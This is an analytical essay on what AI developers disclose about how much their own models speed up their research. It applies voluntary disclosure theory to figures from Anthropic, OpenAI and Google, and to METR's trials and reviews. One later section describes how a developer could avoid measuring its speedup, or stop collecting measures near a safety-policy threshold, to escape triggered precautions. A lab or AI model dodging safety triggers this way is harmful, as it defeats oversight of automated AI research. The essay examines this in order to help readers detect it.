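# Voluntary disclosure theory and what AI developers reveal about research speedups

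## What a research speedup figure is and which ones have been published

Voluntary disclosure theory is the study, in accounting and economics, of when firms publish private information that the law does not require them to publish. Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, have such information about how much their own AI speeds up their research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use their models to help build the next ones, and all three have published figures about this speedup, though almost none of those figures measures the speedup itself.

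A research speedup is how many times faster a developer makes AI progress with AI help than it would without it. At 2x, a developer makes in one year the progress that would otherwise take two. Nobody can observe the baseline, which is the same company with the same staff and chips but no AI help.

AI research includes choosing ideas, designing and running experiments, and interpreting the results, and AI does not speed up all of these equally. Suppose a project takes twelve months, six for coding and six for everything else, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding then takes 0.6 months and the whole project takes 6.6, so the project is about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the other work would still take six months, and the project would be only twice as fast.

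By Amdahl's law, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic says it has run into a textbook example, with human review becoming the bottleneck as its model Claude generated more code. The formula is a simplification because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same tasks. In practice, they write more code when code takes less time to write, and try things they would otherwise have skipped.

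People who agree on all this still disagree about how gains in staff productivity convert into overall progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress by making staff more productive would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observes. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research doubts this. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it puts the requirement at around a 5x acceleration of researchers' labour, and argues that 40x would yield much more than a doubling. In the simple formula, 5x doubles progress if labour is about 63% of the work, and 40x does so if it is about 51%. The two positions are therefore closer than they look, because near the ceiling a modest difference in labour's share greatly changes the multiple required.

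### Figures that stand in for a speedup

The most vivid substitute for a research speedup figure is time saved on a task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a human four years. Anthropic offered this as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise, so the fixes did not put the company four years ahead.

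The same report contains a figure of 52x, which measures how much faster a program runs, not how much faster research proceeds. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. These results are strong evidence of skill at one well-specified task, with the goal and scoring fixed in advance.

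Activity measures count AI use or output, such as the share of code that AI writes, the money that researchers spend on coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little supervision), or the hours those agents run. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use of the company's coding agent in its research department was 56 times higher by June 2026 than in November 2025. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases the growth rate in its title on later data. A 56-fold increase in use does not mean that OpenAI's research runs 56 times faster, because some of the extra use replaces human work, some adds to it, and an unknown part is waste.

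Growth in benchmark scores is a closer measure of research speedup, because it tracks what research produces. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. But scores also rise when a developer buys more chips or finds a better training method, and Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Tests of AI research skill have other weaknesses. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pointed out that most of these tests have no human baseline, or have one only at 8 or 40 hours, and that agents may solve textbook problems without being able to improve a highly optimised frontier algorithm.

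### What developers have published

Google's figure is a code share, the oldest kind of figure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites it from Google's parent company, Alphabet. In September, Anthropic followed its June report with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced an R&D Automation Index. OpenAI published two reports in 2026 under the main title *Research acceleration*, subtitled *The view inside OpenAI* (6 September) and *The jagged frontier* (18 November).

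| Developer and date | Figure | Definition | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2026 (in Chan and colleagues) | 50% | Share of new code that AI generates | Google |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Over 80% in May 2026 | Share of code merged into the company's codebase that Claude wrote | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 8x | Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | Anthropic |
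| Anthropic, June 2026 | About 4x | Output with Mythos Preview against output with no AI, median answer in March | 130 research staff, rating themselves |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 26% in August, under 1% in February | Share of AI research and development work that Claude "leads" | Claude, rating Anthropic's work |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 3.1 | Eight-hour agent-workdays per human workday, mid-August | OpenAI |
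| OpenAI, September 2026 | Over $600 a day | Median researcher's agent use at the list prices customers pay, mid-August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | 46% and 35% in October, from 23% and 13% in March | Agents' estimated success on tasks of 2–4 and 4–8 human hours | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $2,400 a day | Median researcher's agent use at list prices, October | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | 40% of headcount, or 30% of compute | What staff would give up to keep their agents for three months, median answers | OpenAI staff, in a survey |

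The code shares show that adoption is wide, but little else. Google's 50% and Anthropic's 80% can't be used to rank the two companies, because the dates differ and "new code" may not mean the same thing as "merged code". Anthropic says its 8x figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

The 4x figure deserves more attention because Anthropic asked its staff for the right kind of comparison: their own output with and without AI, on projects they would have worked on regardless. Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower. Even if the 4x figure were accurate, a 4x gain on half of the research process would make the whole process only 1.6 times as fast.

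The R&D Automation Index, the most elaborate of these measures and perhaps the easiest to misread, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL4, or "leads", a person gives a general instruction and then only supervises while the AI does most of the task. Anthropic placed over 90% of its work at AL3 ("collaborates") or above and none at AL5. To build the index, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 nodes at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having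 AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of any standard method.

The index may be the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models, as Bloomberg's reporter wrote (Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*), but it is compatible with very different speedups, so no multiple follows from it. Assuming the shares are shares of research time, research would run 1.35x faster if the work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed. If the further 64% or so in which Claude collaborates also went twice as fast, the speedup would be 2.4x. If supervising and correcting Claude used up all the time it saved, there would be no speedup.

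The investor Tunguz misread OpenAI's September figures. He took the agent-workdays as the arithmetic behind a "3x claim" about productivity, then wondered whether the gain was just a machine working 24 hours while a human works eight. Agent-workdays measure how long the agents ran, so they don't show what the agents achieved. OpenAI warned that progress probably won't keep up with its metrics, because tasks that resist automation take up a growing share of researchers' effort and computing power limits how many experiments they can run. The number of experiments per active experimenter hit a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal.

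The success rates in the November report come closer to measuring useful work, but they vary a lot by type of task: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The headline 46% is a rate among tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not a share of all research, and researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. What the figure means in practice also depends heavily on how much reliability the user needs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam calculated from OpenAI's data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment in the agents' favour. He got about nine minutes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini Argon model.

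OpenAI's trade-off survey can be turned into a rough multiple, though it looks like the softest item in the table. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is worth as much as the full team without agents, then the agents multiply the team's output by at most 1.67, assuming output rises no faster than headcount. The same calculation for compute gives 1.43. Both multiples are based on 101 employees' answers to a hypothetical question, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and a median over separate questions is a weak basis for arithmetic. Still, both are far below the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported and the growth in agent use.

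OpenAI also reported on what its research produced: its internal version of the capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 1.17 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from late 2024, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that the two indices use different mixes of tests. According to The Free Press Journal, the typical OpenAI research employee's agent output rose 124-fold between December and the September report, but the true research speedup, whatever it is, is far smaller.

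So the table contains no research speedup figure. The nearest published estimate comes from METR, an outside organization, which judged in November 2026 that AI help probably explained most of a 1.9-fold rise in the growth rate of Anthropic's internal capability index.

### Who wants the number

A speedup figure matters to investors because a developer that improves its models faster with the same people and chips should have better products sooner, and because spending thousands of dollars per researcher per day on agents makes sense only if the research gains are real. Rivals could use the figure to decide how much to spend on their own agents. Mink, writing in the newsletter The Rundown AI, saw in OpenAI's September figures a potential advantage for labs with early access to strong models and large computing budgets, but noted that its size remains hard to measure. Chan and colleagues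 list decisions for which officials need such data: what reporting to require, whether to mandate a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and how to fit regulatory thresholds to the actual pace of automation. They add that commercial sensitivity may justify giving some metrics only to auditors or key government decision makers.

A developer facing these readers can stay silent, report the speedup in full with the evidence behind it, or disclose partially by publishing some items and withholding others. OpenAI described its November report as a "broader, though still partial, picture", and had said in September that it would balance transparency against the need to protect security and proprietary information. Anthropic has also published much about what its AI does, but much less about how far ahead this puts the company. Readers need to work out what predicts each choice and how much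 they can infer from it about the speedup.

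## Why silence should be impossible: the unraveling result

In the simplest model of voluntary disclosure, a developer publishes its research speedup however low the figure is, because readers will assume something worse if it doesn't. Hart and Grossman (1980) gave an early version of the argument in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*. Grossman (1981) generalised it to any seller who knows the quality of a product in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981) proved it as a result in game theory in *Good News and Bad News*. Economists call the process unraveling because the developers with the highest speedups disclose first, then those with the next highest, and so on down.

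Grossman's example is a box that can hold 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie about it, but he can say as little as he likes. If he says that there are at least six, the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a higher price. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague. By the same reasoning, a developer that claimed a speedup of "at least 1.5x" would get credit for only 1.5x.

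When many sellers compete, the good ones naturally want to set themselves apart. Grossman thought it remarkable that a monopolist would disclose too. Buyers in his model also need no past experience of the seller, because they only have to consider what kind of seller would gain by saying nothing. Both points apply to AI, where there are few developers and outsiders have no record of true speedups to compare with past claims.

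### Five developers

Suppose five developers have research speedups of 1.0x, 1.5x, 2.0x, 2.5x and 3.0x. Readers know these five values but not which developer has which, so they initially treat each value as equally likely for any developer. Every developer wants readers to think its speedup is as high as possible and can prove its true figure at no cost.

If readers learned nothing from silence, they would estimate a silent developer's speedup at the average, 2.0x. The developers at 2.5x and 3.0x would then gain by publishing. But readers can work that out, so they take silence to mean 1.0x, 1.5x or 2.0x, and their estimate falls to 1.5x. Now the developer at 2.0x gains by publishing. The same reasoning then applies to the developer at 1.5x, leaving only the developer at 1.0x with nothing to gain by publishing.

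| Speedups that silence might hide | Readers' estimate of a silent developer | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0x, 1.5x, 2.0x, 2.5x, 3.0x | 2.0x | 2.5x and 3.0x |
| 1.0x, 1.5x, 2.0x | 1.5x | 2.0x |
| 1.0x, 1.5x | 1.25x | 1.5x |
| 1.0x | 1.0x | Nobody |

Only the developer at 1.0x stays silent, so outsiders can infer its speedup from its silence. Each row is a step of reasoning rather than a period of time, so a developer at 1.5x that can follow the argument publishes immediately. The argument also works for a single developer whose speedup might be any of the five values.

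Milgrom's proof reaches the same result without any rounds. Write *v* for a developer's true speedup, and *e*(*v*) for the estimate that readers form after seeing its report or its silence. The developer can always prove *v*, so it never accepts a lower estimate, and *e*(*v*) ≥ *v*. Readers who understand the developers' motives are right on average, so the average of *e*(*v*) over all developers equals the average of *v*. If readers overestimated even one developer, they would have to underestimate another to keep the averages equal, but *e*(*v*) ≥ *v* rules that out. So *e*(*v*) = *v* for every developer.

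If buyers resolved to ignore whatever the seller said, the seller would have no reason to say anything informative, and neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone. Milgrom had to rule out this case, which he considered unreasonable because a buyer who receives precise and relevant information will use it.

Grossman concluded that a law compelling disclosure adds nothing where disclosure is free. Such a law may even do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits bury the useful facts among irrelevant ones. He urged "extreme caution" in applying this conclusion where disclosure is costly.

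### What the proof assumes

The proof needs five conditions:

- Readers know that the firm has the information. Milgrom's buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." If a developer might never have measured its speedup, its silence has an innocent explanation.
- The firm cannot lie. Milgrom had in mind product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world.
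- Disclosure is free. Grossman noted that his theorem fails otherwise, and a developer whose figure would help its rivals may prefer to let readers underrate it.
- All readers rank the news in the same way. Grossman assumed identical consumers and saw a problem in extending his results to many types. An investor may welcome a 3.0x that alarms a regulator, and before a regulator alone the unraveling would start with the lowest figures.
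- Readers draw the right inference from silence.

An analyst can test these conditions one at a time to judge how much to infer from a real developer's silence. The first four depend on facts about the developer and its audience: whether it knows its speedup, whether anyone can check the figure, what rivals would gain from it, and how investors and regulators would each react. The fifth depends on how people reason, which economists have tested with laboratory experiments and box-office data.

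### Whether people treat silence as bad news

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a simple disclosure game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or its absence. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas under full unraveling they would have withheld only the worst news.

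The players' stated beliefs help to explain why. How much senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Senders withheld bad news because they correctly expected to get away with it, not simply because they misunderstood the game. Many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" about undisclosed information, at least when they did not get repeated feedback. A VoxEU column on the experiments concluded that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence."

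Laboratory games might mislead because the players are new to them, but the film industry offers a test with real money. Studios generally show films to critics before release, but sometimes they don't, which is known as a cold opening. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review*, studied 1,303 widely released films and found that cold openings were associated with 10–30% more box-office revenue in the United States, and with disappointed fans. If moviegoers had correctly inferred a film's quality from the studio's decision to withhold it, the film would have earned no more than one of the same quality that critics had seen in advance.

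An earlier version of *To Review or Not to Review* gives more detail on a smaller sample of 890 films from January 2000 to June 2006. Studios withheld 59 of them, or 7%, from critics before release. Critics reviewed these films after release, and their average score on Metacritic, a site that combines critics' ratings, was 25, against 48 for the whole sample. None scored above 55, so silence was a sign of low quality. After allowing for quality, budget, number of cinemas, stars and other factors, the economists found that withholding a film was associated with about 15% more revenue, or roughly $3 million for the average withheld film. Audiences rated these films 0.4 points out of ten lower than comparable films, which is consistent with some viewers having expected too much.

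The timing fits as well. Reviews of a withheld film usually appeared by the Monday after it opened, and when the economists controlled for first-weekend revenue, they found no further gain from a cold opening. They also found no gain in foreign markets or DVD sales.

Films are a good test of the fifth condition because the first and third roughly hold. Studios have a good idea of a film's quality from test audiences, and a screening for critics costs thousands of dollars, while the median film costs $35 million to make. But studios chose which films to withhold from critics, and may have chosen ones that would have done well at the box office anyway. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may have affected their results, so the 10–30% is better read as a correlation than as the effect of silence.

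The economists estimate that moviegoers reason through about one step of the unraveling argument on average (1.12), but that studios withhold films as if moviegoers reasoned through about eight. If so, the studios could have profited by withholding many more films. They may have been learning this, since the share of cold openings rose sharply towards the end of the period. Conversable Economist's *Let Critics See the Movie in Advance* (2012) puts that share at about a tenth. So a firm may disclose nearly everything because it overestimates how sceptical its readers are, and its openness does not prove that they are sceptical.

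### How many credulous readers it takes

To see how much credulity matters in the five-developer example, suppose that some readers always assume a silent developer has the average speedup, 2.0x, while the rest infer correctly. Suppose also that a developer cares about the average estimate across all readers.

If a quarter of readers are credulous, the developer at 1.5x still publishes. Joining the developer at 1.0x in silence would give it an estimate of 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.75 × 1.25, or about 1.44x, which is less than it can prove. Unraveling is therefore complete, although the developer at 1.0x now gets an estimate of 1.25x. If 60% of readers are credulous, the same silence gives an estimate of 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 1.25, or 1.7x, so the developer at 1.5x stays silent. The developers at 2.0x and above publish in both cases.

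A minority of credulous readers thus has little effect on how much developers disclose. Even a large majority protects only developers with below-average figures, so those with high figures should still disclose them.

### Readers of AI developers' reports

Investors, officials and rivals have more at stake than moviegoers do, and more practice at reading company reports. Some outside readers are sceptical, as Redwood Research and Naam were of figures from Anthropic and OpenAI. But both were examining published figures, and it takes a different skill to notice that a figure is missing and judge the developer less favourably for it.

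To draw an inference from silence, readers need to know what to look for. Grossman thought that his theorem applied where a few specific facts mattered to the buyer, because the buyer could ask for them. A house, by contrast, has so many possible defects that a buyer may not know what to ask. A research speedup is easy to ask about once a reader understands the concept and knows that activity measures are different. A reader who mistakes an activity measure for a productivity claim, as Tunguz did, doesn't notice the silence and so infers nothing from it.

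The lack of feedback is a bigger problem. Someone who pays to see a bad film finds out the same evening, but someone who overestimates a silent developer's speedup may never find out, because nobody can observe the baseline without AI. The receivers in the experiment by Jin and colleagues were too trusting when they lacked repeated feedback, and readers of developers' reports are in much the same position. High stakes might make these readers try harder, but without feedback they probably would not get better at interpreting silence.

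Milgrom's second model bears on a further difficulty, the length of the reports. In this model, the seller has many facts, but the buyer can take in only a few. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and a rational buyer assumes that no omitted fact is better than the worst one reported. Suppose a developer measures its speedup on ten kinds of research work and publishes three results: 3.0x, 2.5x and 2.0x. A sceptical reader concludes that the other seven are 2.0x or lower, while a careless reader averages the three and takes 2.5x as the overall speedup.

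Milgrom assumed that the facts being disclosed are independent and comparable. The developers' mixture of code shares, spending and success rates does not meet this assumption, so his rule is only a rough guide here. OpenAI also departed, at least in part, from the predicted pattern of publishing only the best results, because its November report included the tasks at which its agents usually fail.

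Readers are probably less sceptical, then, than the theorem requires. But that alone does not explain why every developer has so far withheld the kind of research speedup figure that, according to the theorem, it should publish. A reader who applied Milgrom's "extreme skepticism" strictly would conclude that AI has not sped up research at any of them, which is hard to reconcile with METR's judgment that AI help has probably sped up Anthropic's progress. Credulous readers would not normally keep every developer quiet, because even if all readers assumed that a silent developer had the average speedup, the developers at 2.5x and 3.0x would gain by publishing.

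The exception is when readers' starting guess is too high. Suppose they have seen the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported for their own output and taken it for the whole company's speedup. A developer that proved its true speedup was 3.0x would then lower their estimate, so it would do better to publish more activity measures and leave the speedup out. Some readers have surely made this mistake, but a great many would have to make it to keep every developer silent. More likely, at least one of the other conditions fails too. The most basic of these is that the developer knows its own speedup.

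## Finding out whether the developer knows its own speedup

A developer that has never measured its research speedup has nothing to publish, so readers can infer little from its silence. Dye (1985) models this possibility in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. In the model, some firms have the information and others don't, outsiders can't tell which is which, and a firm without the information can't prove that it lacks it. Economists call this an uncertain information endowment. It stops the unraveling because a firm with a bad figure can keep quiet and pass for a firm with no figure.

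Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure When the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, showed that informed firms publish every figure above a threshold and withhold the rest. The threshold falls as outsiders become more certain that the firm is informed.

### Hiding among the uninformed

Suppose speedups are spread evenly between 1x and 3x, and 75% of developers have measured theirs. Readers know both facts, but not who has measured. As before, every developer wants readers to estimate its speedup as high, and cannot falsify a figure it publishes. A developer whose speedup is at the threshold *t* is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so readers' estimate of a silent developer's speedup must also equal *t*.

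Some silent developers have no figure. They make up 25% of all developers, and their average speedup is 2x. The other silent developers have a figure below *t*. They make up 0.75 × (*t* − 1)/2 of all developers, and their average is (1 + *t*)/2. The average over both groups has to come to *t*:

*t* = [0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (*t* − 1)/2 × (1 + *t*)/2] / [0.25 + 0.75 × (*t* − 1)/2]

Substituting *x* = *t* − 1 reduces this to 3*x*² + 4*x* − 4 = 0, so *x* is 2/3 and the threshold is a speedup of about 1.67 times. A third of the developers that have measured their speedup fall below the threshold and stay silent. They make up 25% of all developers. Another 25% have never measured, so half of the silent developers are hiding a figure.

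The same calculation for other shares gives:

| Developers that have measured | Disclosure threshold | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding a figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.83x | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 1.67x | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 1.48x | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 1.18x | 10% | 90% |

(There is a shortcut in this example: the share of developers that stay silent is the square root of the share that have not measured.)

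A developer with a 1.5x speedup stays silent when 75% of developers have measured theirs, but publishes when 90% have, because readers are then less likely to think a silent developer simply hasn't measured. Low figures should therefore come out later than high ones as measurement spreads.

The threshold in this example never rises above the average of 2x, however few developers have measured. Dye's model can therefore explain why a developer with a low speedup stays silent, but not why one that knows it is above average would. Even a developer at 1.9x would stay silent only if readers thought that at most about a third of developers had measured.

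### Choosing not to measure

Dye assumed that some firms are uninformed. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) let sellers decide whether to become informed, at a cost that buyers cannot observe. Voluntary disclosure gives sellers a reason to become informed, because they can publish good news and withhold bad news.

In the example with 75% measured, a developer that doesn't measure gets an estimate of 1.67x. One that measures has a one in three chance of finding a figure below the threshold, in which case it stays silent and still gets 1.67x. Otherwise it publishes its figure, which averages 2.33x. Its expected estimate is therefore 2.11x, a gain of 0.44x before the cost of measuring.

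A law that forces developers to publish whatever they measure removes this advantage. A developer that measures can now expect readers to credit it with a 2x speedup on average. Readers also credit a developer that doesn't measure with 2x, because they no longer suspect it of hiding a result. If measuring takes any money or effort, the developer is better off not doing it. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) had reached a similar result in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*. A seller that is free to stay silent may test its product and reveal the result, because buyers would otherwise suspect the worst. If the seller must reveal any test result, it may prefer not to test.

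A developer can also be better off not knowing its speedup when a figure triggers duties. Suppose that a developer which knows its speedup is above 2x must take precautions, and that it considers them as bad as a 0.5x drop in readers' estimate of its speedup. It has an even chance of finding such a figure, so measuring carries an expected penalty of 0.25x. Under voluntary disclosure, this is less than the 0.44x it gains from measuring. If it must also publish the figure, measuring brings no gain to offset the penalty.

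Anthropic's safety policy contains a trigger of this kind, tied to AI doubling the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

People sometimes avoid information even when it is free. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, let volunteers choose between $6 and $5 for themselves without knowing how the choice would affect another player. They could find out by clicking a button, but over 40% didn't.

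An AI developer that knew nothing about its speedup would waste money, because it has to decide how to divide its budget between researchers, agents and chips. It would waste less if it collected data on use, output and success rates but never calculated a speedup from them. It could then truthfully say that it has no figure, though the excuse is weaker if the calculation would be easy.

### How hard a speedup is to measure

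The best-known evidence that people misjudge their own speedup is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) describes its design. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers listed 246 tasks, mostly an hour or two long, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. They mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgment is still a reason to distrust staff surveys.

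METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by about 18% for the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the people and tasks that gained most were missing from the data. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

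*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to save substantial time, and 25% for the programmer who gained most. No reanalysis of the data can include the tasks that programmers never submitted. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed programmers up materially, but that this kind of trial no longer gives a reliable estimate of the speedup.

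A developer could run a better trial than METR did, because it can require its staff to take part. But it would have to slow down some of its own research, and OpenAI's staff said they would rather lose 40% of their headcount than their agents for three months. The result would also apply only to the people or tasks in the trial, not to the whole company. So a developer that says it can't run a clean experiment is probably being honest, but it may still have an estimate.

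Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated the speedup from one published figure, the eightfold rise in code merged per Anthropic engineer. In his simplest model, a researcher's output is code raised to the power β times other work raised to the power 1 − β, where β is the share of time spent coding before AI. If β is a half and AI helps only with code, output is multiplied by √8, or about 2.83.

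One might expect the answer to depend heavily on whether extra code can substitute for other research work, but it barely does:

- If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time to other work. To produce eight times as much code, they must then be coding about 23 times faster, in only 17% of their time. Their output rises 2.75x.
- If code is a good substitute, they spend 95% of their time on it and need to code only 4.2 times faster. Their output rises 3.07x.

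The estimate's weak point is that AI may use more lines to do the same job, and researchers may be writing code that is barely useful. In a version of the model where AI helps less with important code, Kwa's rough correction for longer code lowers the gain to between 1.84x and 2.08x. His central guess is 2.5x, though colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Kwa converts these gains per researcher into overall progress using a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which raises the labour gain to the power 0.55. The 2.83x gain then becomes an overall speedup of 1.77x. Under this formula, doubling overall progress would take a gain of about 3.5x per researcher, compared with Redwood Research's figure of 5x.

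Anthropic could replace several of these guesses with data, since it has the code and can find out how its researchers spend their time. It had also done its own calculation by April 2026, when it wrote that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Kwa notes that Anthropic has not made its method public.

### METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) accepts the conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate. METR based its agreement on outside evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports,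 after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated dangerous research.

The most important question in the survey was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)," so a respondent who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

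Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and wrote that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model. Following up only with people who gave the worrying answer can correct mistakes in only one direction. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative.

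The survey's framing may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling a higher safety level in or out, and put the key question under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

Even with better wording, the survey would not have measured research speedup. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Progress might then be far faster even though AI had not fully automated the work. Anthropic could therefore have received an honest "no" from all 16 people and still not known its speedup.

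Haste or poor design seems a likelier explanation for the coarse answers and one-sided follow-up than deliberate avoidance. They are what one would expect from a company that wanted to rule out a threshold more than it wanted an estimate of its speedup. But Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of the follow-up and some results from its internal monitoring for acceleration. It could have vetoed the review, but it let METR publish without redactions. A company trying not to know its speedup would be unlikely to invite this much scrutiny.

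### Telling difficulty from avoidance

Internal monitoring is the most useful sign, because a developer that tracks its own rate of progress already has much of what it needs to estimate its speedup. Anthropic has gone further and produced estimates, so it can't plausibly claim to have no figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical document published with the model, gave an acceleration of 1.7x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's August risk report had a central estimate just below 2x.

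A developer can claim that its speedup figure is imprecise. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in November that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. METR couldn't give an exact figure either after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a range of 1.3x to 3x for how much faster the company's models are improving, and describes both METR's and Anthropic's researchers as unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

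A developer can't determine its speedup from staff opinion alone. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), while the company's capability index was growing only 1.9 times as fast as before. METR gave the polls very little weight, because staff had put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't carry over to the whole company.

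A developer with an imprecise estimate of its speedup is still informed in Dye's sense. It can publish the estimate with its margin of error, and readers will move their own estimate part of the way towards it. If the figure is higher than readers expected, the developer still gains, though less than it would from a precise estimate.

A developer's compute budget is limited evidence that it knows its own speedup. At $2,400 a day, the median OpenAI researcher's agents would cost about $600,000 over 250 working days at list prices, and a company is unlikely to commit that much without some idea of the return. But to set the budget, it only needs to know whether the next dollar is better spent on agents than on staff or training. It can judge that correctly without knowing how slow its research would be with no AI at all.

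The data a developer fails to collect can be more telling. Chan and colleagues rate headcount, the distribution of computing power and computing's share of research spending as relatively straightforward to track. Records of researchers' time take somewhat more work, and experiments comparing people with and without AI take much more. A developer that has the easier measures but no experiment probably finds the experiment hard to run, but one that lacks even the easier measures, or stops collecting them once they approach a threshold in its own safety policy, is probably trying to avoid learning its speedup.

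A pledge to track an indicator also helps if it names the indicator and a date. After that date, the developer can no longer say that it never checked, so readers can treat silence as bad news again. METR recommended that Anthropic report measures such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs. McCandlish promised in early November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress within weeks, a deadline specific enough that readers can notice if the analysis doesn't appear.

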